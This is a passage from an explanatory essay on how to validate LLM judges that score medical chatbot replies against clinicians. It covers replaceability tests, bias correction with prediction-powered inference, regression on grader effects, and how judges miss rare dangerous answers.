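A majority vote can ignore one clinician's judgments. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the paper's author judged whether 50 responses were appropriate. The author agreed so closely with one clinician that the majority verdict mostly matched the author's. The paper therefore compares its LLM judges with each clinician separately and treats the majority verdict as a secondary standard. All four LLM judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, which a comparison with the majority alone could not have shown.

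The choice of standard can greatly change the result. Li, Li and colleagues cite a study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert is easy to reach by chance. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss always matches at least one expert when they are split, and still does so half the time when they are unanimous. If three experts were unanimous on a third of the items, a coin toss would match at least one of them on 83% of items and the majority on 50%.

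### Comparing the judge with a clinician who was left out

Developers who want a judge to do some of the clinicians' work can check its replaceability, meaning whether its scores are as close to the other clinicians' scores as a clinician's would be. A judge can meet this standard without matching any clinician exactly or having the same average score.

The simplest method compares each grader with the average of the others. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) did this for an LLM judge that rates how well clinicians talk to patients. Five human sources rated the same conversations. One consisted of standardized patients, who are people trained to play a patient, and the other four were outside raters who could watch recordings. Each human source's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.63 to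 0.83. The judge, GPT-5.4, read only transcripts, and its ratings correlated with the average of all five human sources at 0.76.

The judge was therefore within the human range, but the comparison favours it slightly. An average of five is a little less noisy than an average of four, although this would have raised the judge's correlation by only about 0.01. Hasan and colleagues also chose the judge from ten configurations by its performance on the same ratings, partly because it had the smallest average error. They then cite that error, 0.106, as lower than any human's.

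A judge can also qualify to replace a clinician by one measure but badly fail a test of equal means. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three LLMs scored other models' diagnoses for hospital patients. Their average score for diagnostic accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of expert panels, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. Because the second panel rescored only 30 cases, its true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.66. However, the LLMs gave scores about a point lower than the experts did on a five-point scale. The researchers corrected this by fitting a curve from the LLMs' scores to the experts'.

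### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a formal test. It requires at least three people who have all scored the same 50 to 100 items. For a clinician panel, the steps are:

1. Leave out one clinician. For each response, measure how close the judge's score is to the remaining clinicians' scores, and how close the omitted clinician's score is. For numerical scores, the measure is the square root of the average squared difference.
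2. Calculate the share of responses on which the judge is at least as close as the omitted clinician, and the share on which the clinician is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the clinician's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the fact that an LLM costs less than a person.
4. Repeat these steps for every clinician, and adjust the p-values for multiple tests by the Benjamini-Yekutieli method.
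5. Count the clinicians for whom the adjusted test is significant. The judge passes if they make up at least half of the panel.

Step 3 uses a one-sided paired t-test. For each response, d is 1 if only the clinician is at least as close, −1 if only the judge is, and 0 if they tie. With D as the average of d, S as its standard deviation and n as the number of responses:

t = (D − ε) / (S / √n)

A large negative t is evidence for the judge. As in an equivalence test, a small study makes passing harder.

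In the running example, suppose two more clinicians score the same ten responses. The second gives 2, 2, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 5, and the third gives 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Both average 3.5, half a point above the first clinician's average. Each would fail a paired t-test against the first clinician with t = 3.0, as Judge B did. In the table, the first number in each pair is the judge's share and the second is the omitted clinician's.

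| Judge | First clinician omitted | Second omitted | Third omitted | Result with 100 responses and ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.9 | Fails against all three |
| B | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.8 | Passes against all three |
| C | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | Passes against two of three |

The last column again repeats the pattern of scores ten times. Judge A, which passed the tests of means and variances against the first clinician, fails here no matter how many responses the study includes. Judge B does best because it is as lenient as the two new clinicians.

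Judge C passes despite its compressed scores. The test counts how often the judge is closer, not by how much, and a score near the middle of the scale is rarely far from the clinicians' scores. Judge C loses only on the three best responses. A judge that compressed scores at the other end of the scale could pass while failing to recognise the worst responses.

With a margin of ε = 0.2, a judge could pass the test in a large enough study even if its share was 15 percentage points below the clinician's. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) used the test in *LEXAM* to select judges for answers to law exams from the University of Zurich. They describe the judges that passed as outperforming human experts, but a pass with a positive margin doesn't establish that.

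Calderon and colleagues found that at least one of six LLMs passed their test on nine of ten datasets. They recommend comparing judges by the average of each judge's shares, which is 0.43 for Judge A, 1.0 for Judge B and 0.77 for Judge C.

### Replacing one score at a time

Large studies rarely have the same clinicians score every item. *AltRA-Test*, whose authors include all three creators of the earlier test, does not require this. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human scores for each item. It then replaces one of each item's three scores with the LLM's score and calculates how much Krippendorff's alpha changes across the sample.

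The LLM passes if the data rule out a fall in alpha larger than a margin, which for panels of three is:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among the humans)

The test tolerates a larger loss when people disagree more, with a margin of 0.02 if the human alpha is 0.8 and 0.07 if it is 0.3. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so the paper recommends the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Of the eight factors the psychiatrists scored, only active listening reached that level, at 0.209.

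The paper tested 18 LLMs on up to 20 datasets. With the default prompt, the LLM passed in 71 of 201 combinations of LLM and dataset. In 49 of those 71, replacing a human score with the LLM's raised alpha. One image dataset had correct labels, so the verdicts could be checked against accuracy. On that dataset, nine combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

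A judge can raise agreement by matching the majority or by giving scores between those of clinicians who disagree. This is useful if the clinicians' differences are noise. If those differences reflect a real range of clinical opinion, the test's equivalence variant is more suitable.

Developers can also run the test separately for each group of raters. On ratings of chatbot safety, four LLMs passed against the whole pool of raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. With enough clinicians, a developer could test a judge separately against those who put safety first and those who put engagement first.

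### Twenty-seven clinicians and the correction for noise

Weilnhammer and colleagues compared correlations. They could not have used either test, because only 8 of the 375 exchanges in their validation study had ratings from three clinicians. The 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, of how concerning a chatbot's reply was from a mental-health perspective. The correlation was 0.49 between a clinician's rating and the judge's, and 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange.

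The researchers conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. But only 104 exchanges had ratings from more than one clinician, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between clinicians runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, which includes 0.49.

A correlation of 0.49 also understates how closely the judge follows the clinicians' shared opinion, because noise in a single clinician's rating lowers it. If two clinicians share an opinion and differ only through independent noise, each correlates with the shared opinion at the square root of their correlation with each other, here √0.41 = 0.64. Dividing by this figure removes the effect of the noise:

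judge's correlation with the shared opinion = 0.49 / √0.41 = 0.77

This estimates how well the judge would correlate with the average of very many similar clinicians. It doesn't correct for noise in the judge's own scores, because a developer would have to use those scores as they are.

The correction assumes that all the clinicians are equally noisy and that their errors are independent of one another and of the judge's errors. If the clinicians and the judge all wrongly mark down blunt replies, for example, the formula treats their shared mistake as part of the correct answer. It also assumes that the two correlations apply to the same kind of exchange, although one uses all 375 exchanges and the other only 104. Both are rank correlations, for which the formula is only approximate.

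The result is also imprecise. The corrected figure would be 0.65 if the clinicians' true correlation were 0.56, but 1.0 if it were 0.24, which would mean the judge correlated perfectly with the clinicians' shared opinion.

The choice of exchanges probably favoured the judge. The researchers drew roughly equal numbers from each of the judge's ten score levels, which spread its scores more widely than usual. If the judge's scores had half as much variance in ordinary conversations and nothing else changed, the two correlations would be 0.37 and 0.33 instead of 0.49 and 0.41, and the corrected figure would be 0.64.

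The researchers also subtracted each clinician's average from their ratings before calculating the correlations, so the comparison ignores how harshly each clinician rated overall. Of the 27 clinicians, 17 didn't disclose a specialty and none of the other 10 was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist's ratings of whole conversations had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 with the judge's, but that psychiatrist had helped design the evaluation.

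### When the human baseline is low

Noisy clinicians are easy for a judge to match, so careless grading by clinicians would make even a weak judge look able to replace one of them. A judge correlates with a clinician as well as another clinician does if its correlation with the clinicians' shared opinion is at least the square root of the correlation between clinicians. If clinicians correlate at 0.8, the judge needs 0.89. If they correlate at 0.41, it needs 0.64, and at 0.1 it needs only 0.32.

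A noisy rater can still be useful on a panel. A single clinician in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study would correlate at only 0.64 with the clinicians' shared opinion, but the average of three would reach 0.82 and the average of ten 0.93. On the same assumptions, the judge's 0.77 is about as good as the average of two clinicians. Replacing one member of a three-person panel with the judge would raise the panel's correlation from 0.82 to 0.85. A hospital that already relies on one or two clinicians per answer could therefore reasonably add the judge, even though the human baseline is low.

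However, that argument supports replacing one clinician, not the whole panel. Adding clinicians keeps improving the average because their errors differ, while an LLM judge tends to repeat its own. When Weilnhammer and colleagues rescored whole conversations with reworded versions of the rubric, the scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.96. If the judge's errors are that stable, averaging many runs would still leave the judge near 0.77, below a panel of three clinicians.

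A second LLM might not help much either. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.91 on an overall measure of risk, far more closely than any two clinicians' scores did on single exchanges. Some of that agreement could come from errors the two models share. As *AltRA-Test* acknowledges, replacement tests can't detect errors that an LLM shares with the human annotators, so a panel of only LLMs could repeat those errors unnoticed.

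The reply also holds only if the clinicians' disagreement is noise. Adding psychiatrists would make the average score for boundaries more precise, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must tell users that it is an AI. A developer would first have to choose a standard and then compare the judge with clinicians who apply it.

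## Estimating averages, ranking models and flagging single answers

How closely a judge has to match the clinicians depends on how the developer will use its scores. The mean test is easiest to defend when the developer wants only a model's average, such as a chatbot's monthly safety score. Suppose a judge's errors on single responses average zero, with a standard deviation of one point. Over 1,000 responses, they would typically shift the monthly average by only about 1 / √1,000 = 0.03 points. Errors that cancel do little harm here because nobody acts on the individual scores. Li, Li and colleagues see potential for LLM judges in this kind of routine monitoring at scale, not in replacing clinicians' review.

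To estimate an average score, the grader's bias must be small, or the developer must know it and be able to subtract it. For ranking models, the bias can be large as long as it is the same for every model compared. To flag single answers for a clinician to read, the grader needs to agree with clinicians response by response, because errors on different answers no longer cancel out.

Suppose Model X wrote the first five responses in the running example and Model Y wrote the last five. The clinician's average score is then 2.2 for Model X and 3.8 for Model Y. The developer also wants to flag every response that deserves a 1 or a 2, and the clinician gives three such scores.

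| Judge | Error in the overall average | Model Y's lead (clinician 1.6) | Low-scoring responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 1 of 3 | 0 |

Judge A gets the overall average exactly right but gives both models a 3.0. If the developer switched from Model X to Model Y, the clinician's average would rise by 1.6 points, while Judge A's would not change and Judge C's would rise by only a quarter as much as the clinician's. The argument for the mean test therefore holds only while the responses stay about as good as those in the validation study, but a monitoring programme is meant to detect changes in quality.

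### A bias that depends on the model

Suppose two other models, P and Q, each have 100 responses. The clinicians' averages are 3.2 for P and 3.8 for Q. The judge scores P 0.5 points too high and Q 0.5 points too low, so its averages are 3.7 and 3.3, and it ranks the worse model first. With these errors, it would reverse any true lead for Q of less than one point.

Pooling the 200 responses hides this. Both graders average 3.5, so the paired t-test gives t = 0. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 within each model, the 90% interval for the pooled difference runs from about −0.13 to 0.13, which would also pass a strict equivalence test. If both graders' scores have a variance of 1.2 within each model, their pooled variances are close, at 1.24 and 1.29, and their pooled correlation is 0.51, only slightly below the 0.58 within each model. Testing each model separately would reveal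 the problem, with t = 5 for P and −5 for Q.

Unequal bias does not always reverse a ranking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge with fixed error rates overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of incorrect ones, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 40% of the time scores 42%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 40, but the ranking stays the same. Judge C has a similar effect on Models X and Y. The ranking can reverse only if the judge treats equally good answers differently depending on which model wrote them.

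### Replies by a chatbot and by clinicians

*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* gives a clinical example. The researchers collected 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, each with the care team's reply and a reply from a GPT-4-based assistant. Clinicians graded all 314 replies blind. They rated the care team's replies higher on completeness, correctness and clarity, and the assistant's higher only on empathy. According to the text, GPT-4 and the three other LLM graders rated the assistant's replies higher on all four criteria.

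GPT-4o gave the assistant an average of 17.70 out of 20 and the care team 15.83. Gemini 1.5-Pro gave them 15.05 and 13.14, and Llama 3.1 gave them 15.5 and 13.57. The averages for GPT-4 are less certain because a figure caption contradicts the text, giving 17.7 for the assistant and 19.45 for the care team.

The assistant's lead was 1.87 points when graded by GPT-4o, 1.91 by Gemini and 1.93 by Llama, so the grader from the assistant's own developer gave it no larger a lead than the other two did. A bias towards machine-written replies, shared by all three graders, fits these numbers better than the paper's explanation, self-preference. The clinicians may also have been biased, since blinding could not stop them from recognising how a colleague writes.

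The LLM graders also scored lower overall than the clinicians. Adding a constant to every LLM score would make the averages match without changing the assistant's lead.

Outside medicine, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that a group of reference search systems all ranked above every LLM-based system when scored with human labels, but below every one when scored by LLM judges.

A judge can also be harsher on a model from its own family. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but it appeared to be behind by 11.5 points when Gemma 4 was the judge and by 12.7 when Mistral Large was. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so either judge's results would have supported a confident but wrong conclusion.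 Checking only whether a judge shares a developer with one of the models would not have revealed these errors.

Small biases in LLM judges can create an apparent difference between groups that don't differ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tested six LLM judges on 860 real student essays on four topics. The judges' average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which many researchers would accept. But those averages differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

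In the paper's simulations with scores on short scales, the risk of such false findings was highest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's scores have little noise. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8's leniency on empathy also differed by up to 0.23 points between versions of the counsellor. This could reverse the order of two versions only if they were less than 0.23 points apart.

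### Severe judges and stable rankings

A very harsh judge can rank models well. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, had a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 score diagnoses for 300 South African hospital cases. This appears to be the jury that *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* compared with a second human panel. Panels of two physicians had scored 330 of the same diagnoses from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. The panels' averages ranged from 3.0 to 3.7, and the jury models' from 2.5 to 3.3. The jury models matched the panel's score exactly only 20% to 32% of the time.

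Yet the jury ranked eight sources of diagnoses in nearly the same order as the panels did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was 0.78, so the jury and the panels agreed on the order of about 25 of the 28 pairs of sources. A test of equal means would have rejected this jury, even though the jury could be used for ranking.

Rouillard and colleagues also tested whether jury models favoured diagnoses from their own developer. The estimated advantage was at most 0.041 points on any dimension, and no 95% interval extended beyond 0.082. Any favouritism is therefore too small to matter beside a severity of half a point or more.

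The jury had the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as an answer key, whereas the graders of patient messages had a rubric and the patient's record. A judge that compares an answer with a key is less able to reward style, which may explain why the studies differ. The jury's result on favouritism doesn't show that LLMs grade physicians' work fairly, because it comes from comparing one developer's models with another's.

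*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of Brazilian student essays, shows that correlation with human scores is a poor measure of a judge's severity. In this non-clinical but unusually complete study, twelve LLM judges each scored the same 977 essays three times. All twelve correlated with the human scores at about 0.5, but on the scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below.

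A severity of 189 points would not affect a ranking if the judge applied it equally to every essay. Constant differences of this kind between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, but another 14.3% came from differences between judges that varied from essay to essay. Updating the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, so scoring one chatbot before the update and another after it would have made the first seem much better, relative to the second, than it was.

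Adding judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to disagree with people on the same comparisons. The paper also cites work on text ranking in which disagreements clustered among pairs of similar quality. Rankings of clearly different models are therefore more trustworthy than rankings of close competitors.

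### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

A developer can keep a biased judge and correct its averages. The judge scores a large set of responses, and both the judge and the clinicians score a smaller random sample from the same source. Then:

corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (clinician − judge) on the double-scored sample

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically, instead of trying to build a better judge.

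If the two sets don't overlap, the standard error is:

√(variance of the judge's scores / N + variance of the differences / n)

N is the size of the large set, and n is the size of the double-scored sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for right-or-wrong verdicts and proves that the corrected average is unbiased for any sample sizes.

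Suppose Judge B averages 3.90 on 1,000 new responses, and clinicians score another 100 responses 0.45 points lower than Judge B on average. The corrected average is 3.45. With the variances from the running example, the standard error is √(1.17/1,000 + 0.28/100) = 0.063, giving a 95% interval from 3.33 to 3.57. A developer who treated the 0.45 as exact would report a standard error of 0.034, which is too small because the 0.45 is itself an estimate from 100 responses.

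The table compares the three judges with using only the clinicians' 100 scores.

| Method | Standard error | Clinician scores needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 0.115 | 100 |
| With Judge A | 0.167 | 48 |
| With Judge B | 0.063 | 338 |
| With Judge C | 0.083 | 194 |

Using Judge B's scores more than triples the value of the clinicians' work, even though Judge B fails the paired test of equal means. Judge A passes that test, but using its scores makes the estimate worse than ignoring them would. Newer versions of the method avoid such losses by weighting a judge's scores according to how well they follow the clinicians' scores. Judge A's scores would get a weight of zero.

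How much a judge helps depends mainly on its squared correlation with the clinicians. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The median correlation of 0.69 in Li, Li and colleagues' review gives a squared correlation of about 0.48, which meets the recommendation. In Badawi and colleagues' data, Claude's correlation with experts on understanding was 0.33, or about 0.11 squared, which is below the 0.2 minimum even though its average was almost perfect. Even a judge at 0.4 may save little human scoring. If humans score 30 of 300 responses, such a judge adds the equivalent of about 17 more human scores.

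The paper recommends at least 30 double-scored responses per model or condition, excluding any that the developer used to tune the judge's prompt. The responses also have to be a random sample. If clinicians grade only responses that look suspicious, the correction will reflect the judge's bias on those responses.

To compare models, the developer needs a double-scored sample from each. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 responses from each of Models P and Q, and both the judge and clinicians score another 50 from each. The judge's scores alone put P ahead by 0.4 points. Correcting each model separately, by −0.5 for P and 0.5 for Q, restores Q's lead of 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.0. If the developer instead pooled the 100 double-scored responses, the correction would be zero for both models, and P would keep its false lead, with a misleadingly narrow interval from 0.3 to 0.5.

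Fiedler found that a shared correction can be worse than none. One common method estimates the judge's error rates once and applies them to every model, which saves labelling. On the biology questions, it widened Gemma 3's apparent deficit from 11.5 points to 21.8 with one judge and from 12.7 to 33.0 with the other. The method divides by a measure of the judge's accuracy, which magnifies any mismatch between models when the judge is weak. Separate corrections with prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Both judges had been close to guessing on Gemma 3's answers, and in such cases Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion instead of looking for a better formula.

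### Grader effects and model effects in one regression

The correction removes a bias without explaining it. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, use regression to find where the differences come from. With two graders and two models, the core of the regression can be written as:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁ × grader + b₂ × model + b₃ × grader × model

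Here "grader" is 1 for the judge and −1 for the clinicians, and "model" is 1 for Q and −1 for P. Fitting this to the four averages in the earlier example (3.2 and 3.8 from the clinicians, 3.7 and 3.3 from the judge) gives:

- b₀ = 3.5, the overall average
- b₁ = 0, so the judge is neither severe nor lenient overall
- b₂ = 0.05, so Q leads by 0.1 when the clinicians' and the judge's views are averaged
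- b₃ = −0.25, so the judge's view of Q's lead is a full point lower than the clinicians'

The pooled mean test covers only b₁, but the bias that reverses the ranking is in the interaction b₃. A regression without b₃ would estimate Q's lead at 0.1, midway between the clinicians' 0.6 and the judge's −0.4. If the judge supplied ten times as many scores as the clinicians, the estimate would move most of the way to −0.4. An analyst who wants the gap between the models as clinicians score it therefore has to include the interaction and use the clinicians' estimate.

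Dubois and colleagues apply the formula to an assumed continuous scale underlying the scores, with cut-off points between neighbouring scores that the regression estimates from the data. The steps between scores can therefore differ in size, whereas a t-test treats them as equal. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The analyst can check whether every value in that range is too small to matter, much as in an equivalence test.

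Adding a term for each question to the regression shows which questions are hard, and adding one for each combination of grader and question shows where a grader scores differently from the others. Including response length helps separate a preference for a model from a preference for long answers. If a judge's apparent favouritism disappears once length is included, shortening the answers or changing the judge's instructions may be enough to correct it. With several clinicians and several LLM judges, a hierarchical version can estimate each grader's severity as well as the average for each group.

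In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between graders was below zero. Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated severity and recalculated alpha from simulated scores. Alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from differences in severity. All their examples use invented data, so they show what the method can recover when its assumptions hold but give no evidence about how biased real judges are. The jury study's test for favouritism used a related regression on real scores.

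### Single answers

Correcting a judge's average bias helps much less with decisions about single answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured each judge's average bias on 100 essays and subtracted it, which reduced the typical error on a single essay only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards its average was about right, but it still wrongly failed 10% of all essays and wrongly passed 16%.

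The human scores came from online practice platforms and contain errors, so these figures probably overstate the judge's mistakes. Running the judge several times would not have helped much, because most judges gave nearly the same score on each run.

A developer can choose a more cautious cut-off than the clinicians', but this works only if the judge ranks the bad responses near the bottom. In the running example, flagging everything that Judge B scores 3 or lower catches all three responses that the clinician scored low, with two false alarms. The same rule flags nine of the ten responses for Judge C, which gives a 3 to nearly everything. For Judge A, it flags seven and still misses one of the three.

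Rouillard and colleagues used their jury more modestly, to decide which cases experts should review. The jury compared several LLMs' diagnoses with the treating doctors' diagnosis, and cases in which every LLM scored poorly went to the expert panels. These made up 54% of the 300 cases the panels reviewed. The panels disagreed with the treating doctors in 137 of the 300, and more often where the jury's safety scores were lower. Exact agreement mattered little, because the jury only had to prioritise doubtful cases and an expert made each decision. A validation study needs to count false alarms and missed dangers separately, because a false alarm takes up some of a clinician's time, while a dangerous answer that the judge misses may reach a patient without a clinician reading it.

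## From agreement with clinicians to clinical validity

A hospital that offers patients a chatbot needs to know whether the chatbot gives good care and whether patients are better off for using it. Showing that an LLM judge scores replies as clinicians would is only one step towards answering those questions.

### The links between a score and a patient

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as evaluating an argument. Researchers state every inference that leads from a score to their claim, then assess how plausible each one is. Kane requires the argument to be complete as well as coherent, because a claim can fail at an unstated step. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, similarly holds that validity is a property of the scores' meaning, not of the test itself.

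In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) explain how to use Kane's approach for tests of health professionals. They warn that the label "validated" means only that someone has collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable or may come from a different setting.

For an LLM judge, the argument has three main links:

| Link | Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
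| From score to clinician judgement | The judge scores a response as clinicians would | Agreement on the same responses, and the share of dangerous responses caught |
| From clinician judgement to quality of care | Responses that clinicians score highly under the rubric are good care | Tests with known errors, checks of what the rubric covers, and scores on real conversations |
| From quality of care to patient outcome | Patients do better with chatbots that score higher | Trials and follow-up of patients |

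Tests of equal means and equal variances bear only on the first link, and only weakly, since even Judge A passed both.

A weak correlation at a later stage also limits how much a better judge can help. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with clinicians' opinions, those opinions correlate at 0.7 with the quality of care, and quality correlates at 0.5 with patients' outcomes. If each stage depends only on the one before it, the judge's scores correlate with outcomes at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. A judge that matched the clinicians perfectly would raise this only to 0.35.

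### Ten dangerous answers in a thousand

An LLM judge can disagree with clinicians on the answers that matter most without much effect on the usual statistics. Suppose a judge and a clinician panel score 1,000 answers, ten of which are dangerous. The clinicians give each dangerous answer a 1, and the judge gives each a 5. These ten errors raise the judge's average by only 10 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.04 points.

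On the other 990 answers, suppose both graders average 4.0 with a variance of 0.8, and their scores correlate at 0.6. The results for all 1,000 answers are:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Passes (p = 0.16) |
| Equivalence test for the mean, margin 0.1 | Passes (90% interval −0.01 to 0.09) |
| Pitman-Morgan test of equal variances | Passes (p = 0.08) |
| Correlation | 0.53, compared with 0.60 without the dangerous answers |
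| Dangerous answers caught | 0 of 10 |

Even the correlation falls only slightly, and a reader could not tell from a value of 0.53 that the judge had missed every dangerous answer.

Most validation studies are far smaller than this. If 1% of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time. Even a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten, and if a judge caught all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 69% to 100%. To be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 5% of dangerous answers, a developer would need to test it on about 60 of them and see no misses. Clinicians would have to read about 6,000 randomly sampled answers to find that many, so it is more practical to collect or write dangerous answers deliberately.

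### Judges that approved failed diagnoses

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on a set of known failures. The researchers prepared five versions of each of 40 rare clinical cases, most of them with some important clues removed. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, tried to diagnose them. Two physicians and two senior interns scored the outputs from 0 to 1, and the researchers collected 142 outputs that scored 0.25 or less.

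Four LLM judges then scored these failures. Each judge had the full case, the rubric, the model's complete output and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

| Judge | Failures approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 (100%) |

The paper attributes these approvals to fluent writing. On the versions with the fewest clues, diagnostic precision averaged 0.45, but the clinicians still gave GPT-4o-mini 0.88 for communication.

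Another explanation is that the judges read the models' reasoning as well as their final answers. In 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong diagnoses, the correct diagnosis appeared in its reasoning but not in its answer. A judge that looked for the correct diagnosis anywhere in the output could have given credit for it. If so, showing the judge only the final answer would remove part of the problem.

The judges in this study were small models and are now old, so their approval rates are a poor guide to how current judges would do. The set also contained only bad answers, so it doesn't show whether HuatuoGPT-o1 approves almost everything or recognises good answers but is far too lenient with bad ones. Including a few good answers would have exposed the first fault. But developers can repeat the basic check with any judge by running it on answers that clinicians have already rejected, along with some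 they accepted.

### Errors in both directions

A judge can agree well with clinicians overall and still miss many harmful responses. In Bentley and colleagues' VERA-MH study of simulated conversations about suicide risk, the main judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' consensus (0.81) about as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other (0.77). The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" on 106 ratings. The four LLMs tested as judges gave the same verdict on 77% to 85% of these, so each missed at least 16.

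The paper describes the judge's disagreements with clinicians as most often conservative, but they were split about evenly between the two directions. GPT-4o overestimated the risk in 53 comparisons with individual clinicians and underestimated it in 61. The paper's description does fit the most common mismatch, in which the judge chose "high potential for harm" and a clinician chose "best practice". This mismatch made up 46 of 232 disagreements.

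Against the clinicians' consensus, GPT-4o was stricter 25 times and more lenient 25 times, but the balance differed across parts of the rubric. On guiding users to human care, it was stricter in ten cases and more lenient in four. On asking users directly about suicidal thoughts or safety, it was stricter in five and more lenient in eight. A test of equal means on the pooled ratings would probably detect no overall severity or leniency, but severity on other items doesn't correct a judge's leniency about whether a chatbot asks about suicide.

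### A judge that never abstains

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) let graders abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. Their benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from German medical exam preparation, each with answers from five LLMs. For every answer, physicians and nine LLM judges chose correct, incorrect or abstain.

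All ten physicians graded a core set of 200 questions. On average, a physician's kappa with the consensus of the other nine was 0.709. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the consensus of all ten. Philipp and colleagues caution that the overlapping confidence intervals do not establish equivalence.

The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest group of questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never abstained on any of the 19,000 answers. Gemini therefore flagged none of the core-set answers, about one in eight, on which its grade differed from the physicians' consensus.

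Kappa doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out abstentions. A physician can avoid a possible disagreement by abstaining on a difficult answer, but a judge that always answers can't. This makes Gemini's kappa somewhat more impressive as a measure of knowledge. However, a hospital that wants a judge to pass doubtful cases to a clinician couldn't identify those cases from Gemini's verdicts.

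The instructions may explain part of the difference. They told graders to abstain only when they lacked expertise, and a model with broad medical knowledge may have less reason to do so than a neurologist grading a question about another specialty. Philipp and colleagues also note that how often a grader abstains does not show whether it abstains on the answers it would get wrong. To find out, a developer could ask the judge for its confidence and check whether its errors are concentrated among the low-confidence verdicts.

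### Errors that clinicians and judges share

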